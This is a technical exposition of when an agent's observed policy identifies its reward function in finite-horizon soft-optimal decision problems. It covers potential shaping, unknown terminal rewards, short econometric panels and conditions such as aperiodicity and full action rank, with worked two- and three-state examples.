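The left side is the total reward of the trajectory. On the right side, the analyst knows everything except V_0(s_0), which is one number per starting state. Without discounting, the sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the trajectory's probability given its start, so a trajectory has probability exp((total reward − V_0(s_0))/λ). (Kim and colleagues leave the entropy undiscounted, so in their version this exponential form also holds with discounted rewards.)

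The table gives these totals for the two-state example. The second action does not affect the total, so each row covers two trajectories, one for each second action. The probability shown is for each trajectory separately, given the starting state.

| Start | First action | Probability of each trajectory | Total, original reward | Total, myopic reward | Total, reward with v_1(R) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
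| L | stay | 0.134 | 0 | −2.006 | −2.006 |
| L | switch | 0.366 | 1 | −1.006 | −1.006 |
| R | stay | 0.366 | 2 | −1.006 | −1.006 |
| R | switch | 0.134 | 1 | −2.006 | −2.006 |

Replacing the original reward with the myopic one lowers every total from L by 2.006 and every total from R by 3.006, which are the original soft values at t = 0. The last two columns are identical because those two rewards differ only in φ_1. Under all three rewards, from either start, a trajectory that moves to R (or stays there) at the first decision is worth exactly 1 more than one that does not. Under the original reward, starting in R and staying there is worth 1 more than starting in L and switching, but under the other two rewards these trajectories are equally good. The agent never chooses where it starts, so its behaviour gives no evidence about that comparison.

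### Random transitions

When an action can lead to several states, the shaping term contains the expected next potential, while the following step brings in the potential of the state that the agent actually reached. These no longer cancel. Adding up the changes along a trajectory now gives

φ_0(s_0) + Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^{t+1} [ φ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − (P_t φ_{t+1})(s_t,a_t) ].

Each bracket is the difference between the potential the agent reached and the potential it could expect. It averages to zero given the state and action, but it can be large on a single trajectory.

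Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 10 for being in a certain state at time t, without discounting, and an action at time t−1 leads to that state with probability 1/2. The expected form of shaping subtracts 5 from the reward for the action, so the net change is +5 if the agent reaches the state and −5 if it doesn't. The original form of Ng and colleagues subtracts 10 only if the agent reaches the state, so the net change is zero in both cases. This form depends on the realised next state, so it telescopes exactly on every trajectory.

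Both forms give the same policy because a soft-optimal agent responds only to the expected reward of an action. Cao and colleagues therefore remark that, in a fixed environment, letting the reward depend on the next state adds no generality. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) distinguish two sources of ambiguity in rewards of the form R(s,a,s′). The first is potential shaping on the realised next state. The second, which they call S′-redistribution, is any change that preserves the expected reward of each state and action. For example, if an action can lead to two different states, the reward for reaching one can rise and the reward for reaching the other can fall, as long as the expected reward stays the same. The reward for an impossible transition can change arbitrarily. Going from the realised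 form of shaping to the expected form is an S′-redistribution.

Trajectory totals are therefore no longer identified once transitions are random. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random next state. One reward equals c everywhere. Another equals c except in a state x*, where it equals c + 10 for any action. The agent cannot influence where it goes, so under either reward its soft-optimal policy is to choose actions uniformly at random. Yet the first reward gives every trajectory the same total, while the second gives a higher total to trajectories that visit x* than to those that don't.

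The equivalence theorem covers this pair of rewards too. Suppose there are 10 states, 20 decisions, no discounting and no terminal reward. The potential that connects the two rewards is the expected extra reward still to come, which is φ_t(s) = 19 − t in an ordinary state and 29 − t in x*. An agent that starts in an ordinary state therefore collects 19 extra on average, from an average of 1.9 visits to x*, but about 13.5% of these trajectories never reach x* and collect none.

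The example also refutes what Kim and colleagues call a common misconception, namely that a soft-optimal agent produces each trajectory with probability proportional to its transition probabilities times the exponential of its total reward. Under this formula with λ = 1, each visit to x* would multiply a trajectory's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, as if the agent could control the random transitions. Cao and colleagues describe the formula as the starting assumption of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an influential family of methods. The formula is correct when transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, but not in general when transitions are random.

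The bracketed terms average to zero under any policy, so replacing one reward in the class with another changes every policy's expected total reward from s_0 by the same amount, φ_0(s_0). The observed behaviour therefore determines the difference in expected total reward between any two policies from a given start, even for policies the agent never follows, as long as the environment stays the same. It does not determine how much the total varies between episodes. In the example of Kim and colleagues, that variation is zero under the constant reward and substantial under the other.

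The difference between expected and realised potentials also matters when an analyst fits a reward to recorded episodes. Instead of using the closest-to-optimal method described earlier, the analyst can choose the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions most likely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two criteria agree, up to the factor λ, when the analyst knows the true distribution of trajectories. The criteria also agree on any finite dataset if the transitions and the starting state are deterministic. With random transitions, the brackets, now computed from the candidate reward's soft values, generally do not average to zero over a finite sample, so the two methods can select different rewards. The closest-to-optimal criterion is convex in every environment, which rules out misleading local optima. The likelihood criterion can be non-convex, and Schlaginhaufen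 and Kamgarpour construct an example with only two states, two actions and two decisions.

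## Known, unknown and wrongly assumed terminal rewards

Knowing the terminal reward g rules out every potential that is not zero at time T. Several of the results described so far set g to zero. This assumption is harmless in a theorem, but it can be false for a real agent. How much a false assumption matters depends on whether the running reward may vary with time.

### Counting the free numbers

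Suppose there are n states, m actions and T decisions, and the running reward may differ at every time step. The running reward then has Tnm values and the terminal reward g has n. The policy gives Tn(m−1) independent constraints on them, which leaves (T+1)n degrees of freedom, the values of φ_0, ..., φ_T. If g is known, φ_T = 0 and Tn degrees of freedom remain. With 10 states and 20 decisions, knowing g reduces the number from 210 to 200.

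The gain is so small because the last running reward can offset any change in the terminal reward g. If g rises by δ(s), subtracting γ(P_{T−1}δ)(s,a) from r_{T−1}(s,a) restores the Q-values at the last decision and leaves everything earlier unchanged. The corresponding potential is δ at time T and zero at earlier times.

What the analyst does learn from g concerns the last decision. For two actions a and b in the same state,

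r_{T−1}(s,a) − r_{T−1}(s,b) = λ log( π_{T−1}(a|s) / π_{T−1}(b|s) ) − γ[ (P_{T−1}g)(s,a) − (P_{T−1}g)(s,b) ].

When g is known, the right side contains no unknowns. One step earlier, V_{T−1} replaces g, and the analyst does not know V_{T−1}.

Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by setting the payoff of one action to zero in every state and period, then reading the other payoffs as relative to that action. Miller (2023) calls this reading misleading except in a problem with a single decision, in a set of lecture slides titled *Identification*. In the two-state example, staying and switching pay the same in each state. But if we set the payoff of staying to zero at both decisions, the payoff of switching at t = 0 becomes 1 in L and −1 in R. These numbers reflect what the agent will earn at its next decision, which the normalization has moved into the payoffs at the first.

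### Stationary rewards with an unknown ending

Now suppose that the running reward and the transitions are the same at every time step. Absorbing δ into the last running reward is no longer an option, since the last reward would then differ from the others. But take any function φ of the state and use it as the potential at every time, including T. The new rewards are

r′ = r + φ − γPφ and g′ = g + φ.

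The reward r′ is stationary, and by the equivalence theorem it leaves the policy unchanged at every step. These changes to the reward, which have one free number per state, are also undetectable with an infinite horizon. So if g is unknown, a finite horizon identifies the reward no better than an infinite one, even though the policy varies with time.

If g is known, then φ_T = 0, so a potential that is constant over time must be zero throughout. The remaining potentials vary over time but add the same amount to the reward at every step. One example is φ_t = c(1 + γ + ... + γ^{T−1−t}), which adds the constant c to every running reward. The next section gives the conditions under which all remaining potentials have this form.

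Choosing φ = g′ − g changes the terminal reward from g to any other g′. So if a stationary reward and one terminal reward together explain a policy, any other terminal reward can explain the policy equally well when paired with a suitable stationary reward. Behaviour therefore cannot provide evidence against g = 0. It also follows that a theorem for g = 0 covers every known g. Kim and colleagues assumed a terminal reward of zero, while Cao and colleagues allow any known terminal reward, and replacing r by r − g + γPg reduces the second case to the first.

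The same substitution repairs a step in a proof by Shehab and colleagues. They look for stretches of an episode over which a single reward explains the policy, and they need to show that whether such a reward exists does not depend on the value at the end of the stretch. They absorb the change in end value into the last reward of the stretch, so that reward no longer equals the others. A time-constant potential makes the same change to the end value and keeps the reward constant over time, so their conclusion still holds.

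The table lists the counts. Its last two rows assume an environment that meets the conditions in the next section. The count n+1 is the n values of φ plus the one constant that can be added to every running reward.

| Running reward | Terminal reward | Free numbers | 10 states, 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May vary with time | Unknown | (T+1)n | 210 |
| May vary with time | Known | Tn | 200 |
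| Stationary | Unknown | n+1 | 11 |
| Stationary | Known | 1 | 1 |

### Two stationary rewards for the same behaviour

In the two-state example, the original reward is 1 in R and 0 in L. Applying the potential φ(L) = 0 and φ(R) = −1 at every time leaves the reward for staying in L at 0 and raises the reward for switching from L to 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1. In R, the reward for staying remains 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and the reward for switching falls to 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. The agent therefore receives 1 for moving to R or staying there, and the terminal rewards are 0 in L and −1 in R.

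The policy is the same as before. At t = 1, an action that leads to R gives a reward of 1 and then a terminal reward of −1, while an action that leads to L gives 0 for both. The agent is therefore indifferent, and both states have soft value log 2. At t = 0, the action that leads to R is worth 1 more than the other because of its immediate reward, so the agent takes it with probability 0.731.

Other terminal rewards lead to further explanations of the policy. In the next table, g(L) is 0 in every row, and each row shows the stationary reward that fits the policy for the given g(R). This reward is unique up to an added constant.

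| Assumed g(R) | L, stay | L, switch | R, stay | R, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

With g(R) = 1, the agent appears to dislike going to R and to enjoy leaving it, but it still goes there for the rewards that follow.

In every row, the reward for staying in R is 1 more than the reward for staying in L, and the rewards for going from L to R and back sum to 1. Without discounting, a time-constant potential cancels around any route that returns to its starting point. An analyst who doesn't know g can still compare such round trips of equal length, but cannot tell how the reward for a round trip is split between the way out and the way back.

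### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the true rewards are r and g, and the analyst assumes a terminal reward of zero. Apart from a constant, the analyst will then find

r̂ = r − g + γPg.

The added term is the expected form of the shaping bonus of Ng and colleagues, with Φ = g. It turns a reward at the end of the episode into a reward at each step for progress towards good final states. For example, suppose a delivery robot receives no reward during its shift and a reward of 10 if it finishes at its charging dock. Without discounting, the analyst will conclude that the robot gains 10 each time it drives onto the dock and loses 10 each time it leaves.

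In the two-state example, suppose the agent actually receives 1 for choosing R and loses 1 for ending the episode there. An analyst who assumes g = 0 will infer that the agent receives 1 for every decision made in R, including a decision to leave. This reward fits the policy perfectly, and it is the only stationary reward that fits with g = 0, up to an additive constant. Observing episodes of other lengths would not reveal the mistake, because the same potential works for every T as long as g stays the same.

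Wrongly assuming g causes as large an error in r̂ in a 1,000-step episode as in a 2-step one, because the formula for r̂ does not contain T. This is true even though g has little effect on early decisions in a long episode. With γ = 0.9, a terminal reward 50 steps away is discounted to about 0.5% of its size. Early in a long discounted episode, the agent therefore behaves almost as it would with an infinite horizon, and such behaviour leaves φ undetermined. The evidence about φ comes from how the policy changes near the end, where g affects decisions most.

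Small errors in g, however, cause only small errors in the inferred running reward. If the assumed terminal reward is wrong by at most 0.1 in every state, the inferred running reward is wrong by at most 0.1(1+γ), apart from the constant. Only differences in g between states matter, because a bonus that the agent receives wherever it ends does not affect its decisions. Knowing g in just one state therefore does not help the analyst find the running reward, but each further state where g is known removes one free number.

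### Records that end before the agent's horizon

Economists often don't know the terminal reward because their data end before the decision problem does. A panel dataset follows the same people or firms over several periods, but a worker observed from age 30 to 35 is also planning for later years. If the record covers the decisions at t = 0, ..., S−1, with S < T, those decisions depend on later ones only through the soft value V_S. The record therefore looks like a complete episode of length S with terminal reward V_S. Unlike a true terminal reward, V_S depends on every reward and transition after the record ends.

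*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) considers two periods of data in which both the payoffs and the second-period values are unknown. The researcher must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the taste shocks, the first-period payoff of one reference action in every state, and the second-period value of that action in every state. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the data. If the researcher fixes these quantities differently, another set of payoffs fits just as well.

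Magnac and Thesmar also identified a quantity without assuming anything about second-period values. Given the discount factor and the shock distribution, the data determine the difference in expected value between two plans. In the first, the agent takes some action now and the reference action in the next period, and in the second it takes the reference action in both periods. Under both plans, it behaves optimally afterwards.

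If the two-state example is extended to T = 3, with the original reward and g = 0, the agent heads for R with probability 0.731 at each of the first two decisions. Suppose a researcher observes only those two decisions. The value after the record, V_2, is 1 higher in R than in L, so a researcher who sets it to zero will wrongly infer a reward of 1 for choosing to go to R or stay there. The researcher will still compare plans correctly. Starting in L, switching and then staying is worth 2 more than staying twice. Of this, 1 actually comes from making the second decision in R and 1 from being in R after the record ends, but the researcher attributes 1 to each of the two observed choices.

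If the record also included the third decision, at which the agent is indifferent, the same method would return the original reward. For this reason, Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, object to setting the end value to zero. They call it a "crippling limitation" that the inferred payoffs then depend on an arbitrary choice whose meaning changes with the length of the panel.

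Observing the true last period resolves only part of the ambiguity in the rewards. Many studies assume a terminal date and specify the final values of some actions. According to Magnac and Thesmar, choices at that date can test these values if they are specified for more than the reference action. If they are specified only for the reference action, the data cannot test them, and the researcher still needs that action's payoff in every earlier period. This agrees with the count for time-varying rewards, where knowing g removes only n of the (T+1)n free numbers.

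The count changes if the researcher already knows those reference payoffs. Arcidiacono and Miller show that when one action pays zero in every state and period, the unknown end value leaves at most X − 1 free numbers in the payoffs for the recorded periods, where X is the number of states the agent can reach just after the record ends. The limit is X − 1 rather than X because adding the same constant to all end values doesn't affect the inferred payoffs. With 10 such states, at most 9 numbers remain free, however many periods the record covers. There can be fewer if different choices lead to the same later states, as with stopping actions.

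Stationary payoffs can reduce the number further. Arcidiacono and Miller consider two actions and two observed periods. One action has a payoff of zero, and the other has the same unknown payoff in both periods. Subtracting one period's equations from the other's eliminates the unknown payoff and leaves linear equations for the end value. These determine the end value up to a constant if a matrix built from the transition probabilities has rank n−1, which the researcher can check before looking at any choices.

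When rewards and transitions are stationary but the terminal value is unknown, the rewards are determined only up to a time-constant potential φ. Knowing the reward for action a then requires φ(s) = γ(Pφ)(s,a) in every state s. In the two-state example, knowing the reward for switching forces φ(L) = φ(R), which determines the remaining rewards. Without discounting, knowing the reward for staying doesn't help, because φ(s) − φ(s) is zero for every φ. With γ = 0.99 it would be enough in principle, but φ would change that reward by only 1% of φ, and a small error in the estimated policy could hide the change.

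### What a short record can still predict

The published version of this work, Arcidiacono and Miller (2020), *Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels*, shows that a short panel identifies how choices would respond to a temporary change in payoffs, even though it does not identify the payoffs.

For a soft-optimal agent, we can derive the response directly. Suppose that a policy adds a known amount Δ_t(s,a) to the reward at some steps within the record and changes nothing afterwards. Let D_t(s) be the resulting change in soft value. Since V_S is unaffected, D_S = 0. Working backwards,

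D_t(s) = λ log Σ_a π_t(a|s) exp( [Δ_t(s,a) + γ(P_t D_{t+1})(s,a)] / λ ),

and the new probability of each action is proportional to its term in the sum. The formula contains the old policy, the transitions and the known change, but neither r nor V_S. Every reward in the equivalence class therefore gives the same prediction.

If the agent with three decisions is told in advance that it will get a bonus of 1 for switching at the second decision, its probability of switching then rises from 73% to 88% in L and from 27% to 50% in R. The bonus also lowers the probability of heading for R at t = 0 from 73% to 64%, because it is worth more in L, where the agent would probably have switched anyway. A researcher using the mistaken reward would make exactly the same predictions.

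Arcidiacono and Miller find that a short panel generally does not identify how an agent would respond to changes in the transitions. It can do so only when the agent can cancel the later effects of its current choice by repeating a single action, and the researcher knows the payoffs of that action. Suppose that switching at the second decision fails half the time. Under the true reward, an agent in L now gains half as much future value by trying to switch, so it tries with probability 62%. Under the mistaken reward, it receives 1 for choosing to switch whether or not the switch succeeds, so the predicted probability stays at 73%.

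A record of fixed length can also come from an agent with an infinite horizon. Van der Laan and colleagues analyse this case with a stationary reward, which leaves the reward ambiguous up to the usual single time-constant potential. To select one reward, they fix the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy.

If an analyst mistook the end of such a record for the end of the agent's problem and assumed g = 0, they would replace the true soft value V with zero. The inferred reward would then be the myopic reward, r − V + γPV = λ log π. The analyst would conclude that the agent gains nothing by planning ahead, however long the record and however far-sighted the agent. The same error occurred in the three-decision example, where the mistaken reward is the myopic reward plus a constant of 1.313.

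### Grounds for assuming a zero terminal reward

With a stationary reward, the analyst cannot justify g = 0 from the behaviour alone and needs some other reason to believe that the agent does not care in which state the episode ends.

The terminal reward g is clearest for an artificial agent whose designer wrote down the objective. If the agent learned to maximise the sum of T running rewards in episodes that actually end after the last of them, g is zero by construction. But some training methods treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received by continuing. That estimate then serves as g, even though the designer never specified a terminal reward.

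For people and firms, the terminal reward g depends on whether the final state affects them after the horizon. A customer who returns a rented machine and pays nothing for wear has no reason to care about its condition on the last day, but an owner who plans to sell it does. Similarly, a worker has reason to care about how much experience they have at the end if it will affect later wages. If the final state has a market price, the analyst can use that price for g, but must also find out how much a unit of money is worth in units of the temperature.

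Knowing something about the form of the running reward can make it possible to test assumptions about the terminal reward g. If the running reward depends only on the state in which the agent decides, the actions available at the last decision differ in value only through g. An agent that chooses evenly at that point, as in the original two-state example, gives no sign of caring where it ends up. A clear preference for some actions would refute g = 0. This test depends on the assumption about the running reward, because a reward for the action itself could produce the same preference.

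If none of these grounds is available, the analyst can report how the inferred reward varies with g, without refitting. If r̂ is the stationary reward inferred under g = 0, the reward for any other terminal reward g is r̂ + g − γPg. In the two-state example, staying in R has a higher reward than staying in L for every g, but switching from L has zero reward only if ending in R is worth the same as ending in L.

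## Rewards that stay the same over time

An analyst who knows the terminal reward and is sure that the running reward is stationary can often recover that reward, up to a constant, from a single policy. With an infinite horizon this is impossible, because the agent's choices mix immediate reward with later value in the same way every time. In a finite episode, the last decision shows how much more one action pays than another, since the only later value there is g. If the agent's preferences in the same state were different at an earlier decision, the later value must account for the difference. (The transitions are also the same at every time step throughout what follows.)

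### When every state is accessible at every time

Take two stationary rewards r and r′ that produce the same policy with the same terminal reward, and let h = r′ − r. By the equivalence theorem, there are potentials with φ_T = 0 and

h(s,a) = φ_t(s) − γ(Pφ_{t+1})(s,a) for t = 0, ..., T−1.

The left side has no time index, so all T equations constrain the same function h. At the last decision φ_T drops out, which leaves h(s,a) = φ_{T−1}(s). The difference between the two rewards therefore depends on the state alone. It is a bonus (or a penalty) that the agent gets for making a decision in s, whatever it decides. One step earlier, the equation becomes

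h(s) = φ_{T−2}(s) − γ(Ph)(s,a).

Neither h(s) nor φ_{T−2}(s) involves the action, so if γ > 0, (Ph)(s,a) can't depend on it either. No action may change the expected value of h at the next state. That makes Ph a function of the state too, with φ_{T−2} = h + γPh, and the equation for T−3 then puts the same requirement on Ph. Going all the way back to t = 0 gives T−1 conditions: no action may change the expected next value of h, of Ph, of P²h, and so on up to P^{T−2}h. Conversely, if h meets all of them, the potentials

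φ_t = h + γPh + ... + γ^{T−1−t} P^{T−1−t}h

solve all T equations, and adding h to the reward leaves the policy unchanged.

Adding a state bonus to the reward leaves the policy unchanged exactly when the agent cannot influence the expected bonus at any later decision. This is always true of a constant bonus. If it is true of no other bonus, the policy identifies the reward up to a constant. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. The agent cannot influence which states it reaches there, so no state bonus changes the policy, and n numbers in the reward remain undetermined however long the episode is.

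With deterministic transitions, the conditions reduce to h(x) = h(y) whenever the agent can reach both x and y from some state in the same number of steps, up to T−1. The agent could have chosen either destination, and a bonus that differed between them would have affected the choice. Chains of these equalities can connect states that have no starting point in common.

A longer horizon adds conditions, but once one of them excludes no further bonuses, no later one will exclude any. The bonuses start with n free numbers, and constant bonuses are never excluded, so at most n−1 conditions can exclude anything. An episode of n decisions therefore reveals as much about a stationary reward as any longer one, if the analyst knows the policy in every state at every time.

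### Recovering the reward in the two-state example

With T = 2, there is only one condition. From L, the agent can stay or switch to R, so h(L) = h(R) and h must be constant.

The analyst can also recover the reward directly. At t = 1 the agent chooses evenly in both states, and g is zero, so the two actions in each state must give the same reward. Call these rewards x in L and y in R. The soft values at t = 1 are then x + log 2 and y + log 2, so R is worth y − x more than L. At t = 0 the agent moves to R with probability 0.731, and the log-odds of that choice, log(0.731/0.269), are 1. Since both actions give the same immediate reward, the preference must come entirely from the difference in later value, so y − x = 1. Rewards of 0 in L and 1 in R fit the policy, as do 5 and 6.

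This argument uses stationarity once, to infer that the two actions have equal rewards at t = 0 because they do at t = 1. Without that step, the myopic reward would fit equally well.

Two decisions are not always enough. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, A, B and C. From A the agent can go to B or C. B always leads to A and C always leads to B, whatever the agent does. With T = 2, the choice in A forces h(B) = h(C), but h(A) remains free because no action affects whether the agent is in A one step later. With T = 3, an agent that starts in A can be back in A two steps later by going through B, or in B by going through C. This also forces h(A) = h(B), so h must be constant. The example therefore needs the full n = 3 decisions.

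### Episodes that all start in the same state

Usually the analyst learns less than this. If every episode starts in A, the agent always makes its first decision in A and its second in B or C. Its behavior then doesn't show how it would have chosen in B at t = 0, so the analyst has fewer equations.

For deterministic transitions, the remaining ambiguity can be found by counting visits to each state. As the analysis of trajectories showed, the policy determines the total reward of every trajectory up to a constant for each starting state. A state bonus therefore leaves the policy unchanged if and only if it adds the same total to every trajectory with the same starting state. Without discounting, that total is the bonus in each state times the number of decisions made there, summed over states. The table lists these counts for the three-state example. Each string of letters gives the states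 in which the agent makes its decisions.

| Horizon | Trajectories from A | Decisions in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ABAB | 2, 2, 0 |
| 4 | ABAC, ACBA | 2, 1, 1 |
| 5 | ABABA | 3, 2, 0 |
| 5 | ABACB, ACBAB | 2, 2, 1 |
| 5 | ACBAC | 2, 1, 2 |
| 7 | ABABABA | 4, 3, 0 |
| 7 | ABABACB and two others | 3, 3, 1 |
| 7 | ACBACBA and two others | 3, 2, 2 |

With four decisions, every trajectory visits A exactly twice, so a bonus for being in A has no effect on behaviour. With five, the counts vary enough that a bonus h leaves behaviour unchanged only if it is the same in all three states. Equal totals for the first two kinds of trajectory require 3h(A) + 2h(B) = 2h(A) + 2h(B) + h(C), so h(A) = h(C). Equal totals for the last two kinds require h(B) = h(C).

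Cao and colleagues work this example with T = 7, where subtracting the rows gives the same two equations. They chose seven decisions because their general construction guarantees that seven are enough, but five suffice. With discounting, even four are enough in principle, because ABAB returns to A at t = 2 and ACBA only at t = 3. However, with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 in A changes the comparison between these trajectories by only 0.0098.

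### Cycles and covering times

Kim and colleagues gave the first general theorem of this kind for soft-optimal agents with deterministic transitions. They represent the environment as a graph with one node for each state-action pair. An arrow runs from (s,a) to (s′,a′) if taking a in s leads to s′. The graph is strongly connected if the agent can get from any node to any other. It is aperiodic if no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle.

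Kim and colleagues prove that, for a strongly connected graph and a single starting state, the policy identifies a stationary reward up to a constant at some horizon if and only if the graph is aperiodic. If two cycles have lengths with no common factor, such as 2 and 3, the agent can combine them to fill any large enough number of steps. It can therefore reach any node in the same number of steps, and its possible routes differ enough to tell the rewards along them apart.

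Aperiodicity is a weak requirement, since one state in which the agent can stay put is enough. Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its movements through a maze should give the mouse the option of staying where it is.

The theorem also gives a sufficient horizon of 2T_0, where T_0 is a number of steps after which the agent, from some first state and action, could be at any node of the graph. Kim and colleagues number the decisions from 0 to T inclusive, so this means 2T_0 + 1 decisions in the notation used here.

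Cao and colleagues give bounds that are often lower. Let d be the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from the starting state to any other state. If the agent can stay in the starting state, d + 1 decisions suffice. If instead two cycles through the starting state have lengths R and R′ with no common factor, d + RR′ decisions suffice. In the three-state example, d = 1 and the cycles have lengths 2 and 3, which gives the seven decisions.

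The following table compares these bounds with the shortest horizons that actually work, without discounting.

| | Two-state example, starting in L | Three-state example, starting in A |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest, policy known in every state | 2 | 3 |
| Shortest, single starting state | 2 | 5 |
| Bound of Cao and colleagues | 2 | 7 |
| Bound of Kim and colleagues | 5 | 11 |

The reward may therefore still be recoverable when episodes are shorter than a bound. A computer can quickly check the exact conditions for the given horizon.

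### The agent must be able to end anywhere

Cao and colleagues also found a necessary condition for identification, which applies to both random and deterministic transitions. They say an environment has full access at horizon T if the agent could be in any state when it makes its last decision, at time T−1. The policy identifies a stationary reward from a single starting state at horizon T only if the environment has full access at T or some longer horizon.

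The result on unknown terminal rewards gives a short proof that, even when the terminal reward is known, the running reward can be identified from the policy only if every state is accessible at time T, which is the same as full access at horizon T+1. Suppose that the agent cannot be in state x when the episode ends at time T. Take a potential that equals 1 in x and 0 elsewhere, at every time including T. The new running reward is still stationary and produces the same policy, as long as the terminal reward rises by 1 in x. But the agent never ends in x, so the terminal reward there has no effect, and knowing it does not help the analyst tell the two running rewards apart.

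This argument also works for graphs that are not strongly connected, where the agent may be unable to return to its starting state. Kim and colleagues left the necessary conditions open for these graphs. For example, if the agent can either wait in its starting state or move to a second state that it can never leave, two decisions identify the reward, because the agent could be in either state at the end.

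Full access is not sufficient to determine the reward from the policy. In the three-state example, an agent that starts in A and makes four decisions has full access, because it can make its last decision in A, B or C. But adding a bonus for A does not change its policy.

### Periodic environments

In a periodic environment, an agent that starts in a given state can reach only some of the states at each time step. In the simplest case, two phases alternate whatever the agent does. For example, if a piece on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at every step, it is on a black square at every other step.

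Cao and colleagues show that in such an environment one can add c to every reward in one phase and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other without affecting behaviour. For example, with γ = 0.9, one can add 9 to the reward for each decision on a black square and subtract 10 from the reward for each decision on a white square. A white square always follows a black one, so the changes cancel in pairs, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The first or last decision may be unpaired, but it changes the total by the same amount on every route.

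Any two numbers would work, because the player never chooses the colour of a square. The colour of the first square alone determines how many decisions are made on each colour and when. Observing every starting square doesn't help, since no action ever changes the expected bonus at a later decision. With enough decisions, the analyst can learn how much more one black square is worth than another, but not how black squares compare with white ones.

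Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, found the same effect by computer in a 5 by 5 grid. The agent chooses one of four directions and moves that way with probability 0.9. Otherwise it moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. With 15 decisions and any single starting cell, the policy identifies the reward up to a constant. When they changed the grid so that the agent could not stay in a cell, this was no longer true. Every step then leads to a neighbouring cell, so the agent alternates between two sets of cells, like the black and white squares of a chessboard.

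They also tested a version with a wall that forces an agent starting in the bottom left corner to go straight up the left edge before it can reach the rest of the grid. The rewards along that edge could take any value without changing the agent's behaviour, because it has to pass through those cells at fixed times.

### Random transitions

With random transitions, a trajectory's total reward is no longer identified, and expected visits have to take the place of visit counts. The last decision still gives the reward up to one unknown number per state. Writing v(s) for the soft value at time T−1, the inversion formula becomes

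r(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π_{T−1}(a|s) − γ(Pg)(s,a),

where the analyst knows everything except v. Cao and colleagues substitute this into the recursion for the earlier decisions. The recursion holds for every action, including those the agent rarely takes, so they can follow any fixed sequence of actions a_0, a_1, ... from the starting state s_0. The result is

V_0(s_0) = Σ_s N(s) v(s) + G.

Here N(s) is the expected discounted number of decisions in state s under the chosen sequence, and the analyst can compute G from the policy, the transitions and g. V_0(s_0) is unknown but the same for every sequence. Each sequence gives one linear equation for the n unknown values v(s).

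Cao and colleagues say the environment has full action rank if n of these lists of expected visits are linearly independent. They prove in their main theorem for finite horizons that full access and full action rank together are enough to identify a stationary reward up to a constant, for any known terminal reward. The constant is undetermined because the visits in each list add up to the same total, 1 + γ + ... + γ^{T−1}. Raising every v(s) by the same amount therefore raises the right side equally for every sequence, and a higher V_0(s_0) absorbs the change.

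The theorem's converse is that the reward is not identified when there is full access but not full action rank. This holds only if the analyst's knowledge of the policy is limited to accessible states. Otherwise, the three-state example is a counterexample, because four decisions from A do not give full action rank, but three are enough to identify the reward when the policy is known everywhere.

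The other qualification is that a fixed sequence of actions prescribes the same action at a given time wherever the agent is. This is a restriction only when transitions are random, because with deterministic transitions the agent's position follows from its earlier actions.

Suppose an agent starts in a hub H, where every action leads to room X or room Y with probability 1/2 each. In a room, it can stay, switch to the other room or return to the hub. Under any fixed sequence of actions, X and Y are equally likely at every time, because staying and switching preserve the balance and returning removes the agent from both rooms. The lists of expected visits to H, X and Y therefore contain at most two that are linearly independent, instead of three, for any horizon. Full access holds with three decisions, so the converse, taken literally, would imply that a bonus of 1 in X combined with a penalty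 of 1 in Y could not be detected.

But the change would alter the agent's policy in X. At the second decision, it makes staying worth 2 more relative to switching, which multiplies the odds of staying by about 7.4 at λ = 1. Going back to the hub provides the remaining comparison, so three decisions identify the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues provide the remedy in a footnote written for a different purpose, where they remark that one can redefine an action as a rule that assigns an ordinary action to each state, such as "stay in X, switch in Y". The rule in this example takes the agent to X for certain and produces a list of expected visits that no fixed sequence could. If the definition of full action rank includes such rules, the converse is correct, because the agent has no reason to respond to a bonus whose expected total is the same under every rule. The sufficient direction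 holds under either definition, because the fixed sequences are among the rules.

Random transitions need not make the reward harder to identify in principle. Cao and colleagues prove that their bounds for deterministic environments still apply if, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states. The analyst can then combine the equations for different actions, with positive and negative weights, as if the agent could choose its next state directly. Cao and colleagues note that this answers a concern of Magnac and Thesmar by showing that a finite horizon and a stationary reward are enough for identification in a sufficiently rich environment.

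The reward is still harder to detect when the agent has less control. Suppose that in the two-state example, each action has its intended effect with probability p and the opposite effect otherwise. The reward is unchanged, so R is still worth 1 more than L at t = 1, but the log-odds of aiming for R at t = 0 fall from 1 to 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, the agent aims for R 69% of the time. With p = 0.51, it does so about 50.5% of the time, and an analyst would need a very large number of episodes to tell this from indifference. Both cases are identified under the theorems, and identification fails only at p = 0.5.

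### Stationarity can be refuted

Every policy with positive probabilities fits some time-dependent reward, but few fit a stationary one. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 decisions, a policy consists of 600 independent numbers. A stationary reward has only 40, and adding the same constant to all of them does not change the policy. For a given g, the policies that fit a stationary reward therefore form a set of at most 39 dimensions in a 600-dimensional space.

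In the two-state example, the policy has four independent numbers and the reward has three that matter, so the policy must satisfy one equation. With a stationary reward, the immediate advantage of heading for R rather than L from a given state is the same at both decisions. The log-odds of heading for R can therefore change between t = 0 and t = 1 only because being in R rather than L is worth a different amount afterwards. That amount does not depend on where the agent comes from, so the log-odds must change by the same amount in L and in R.

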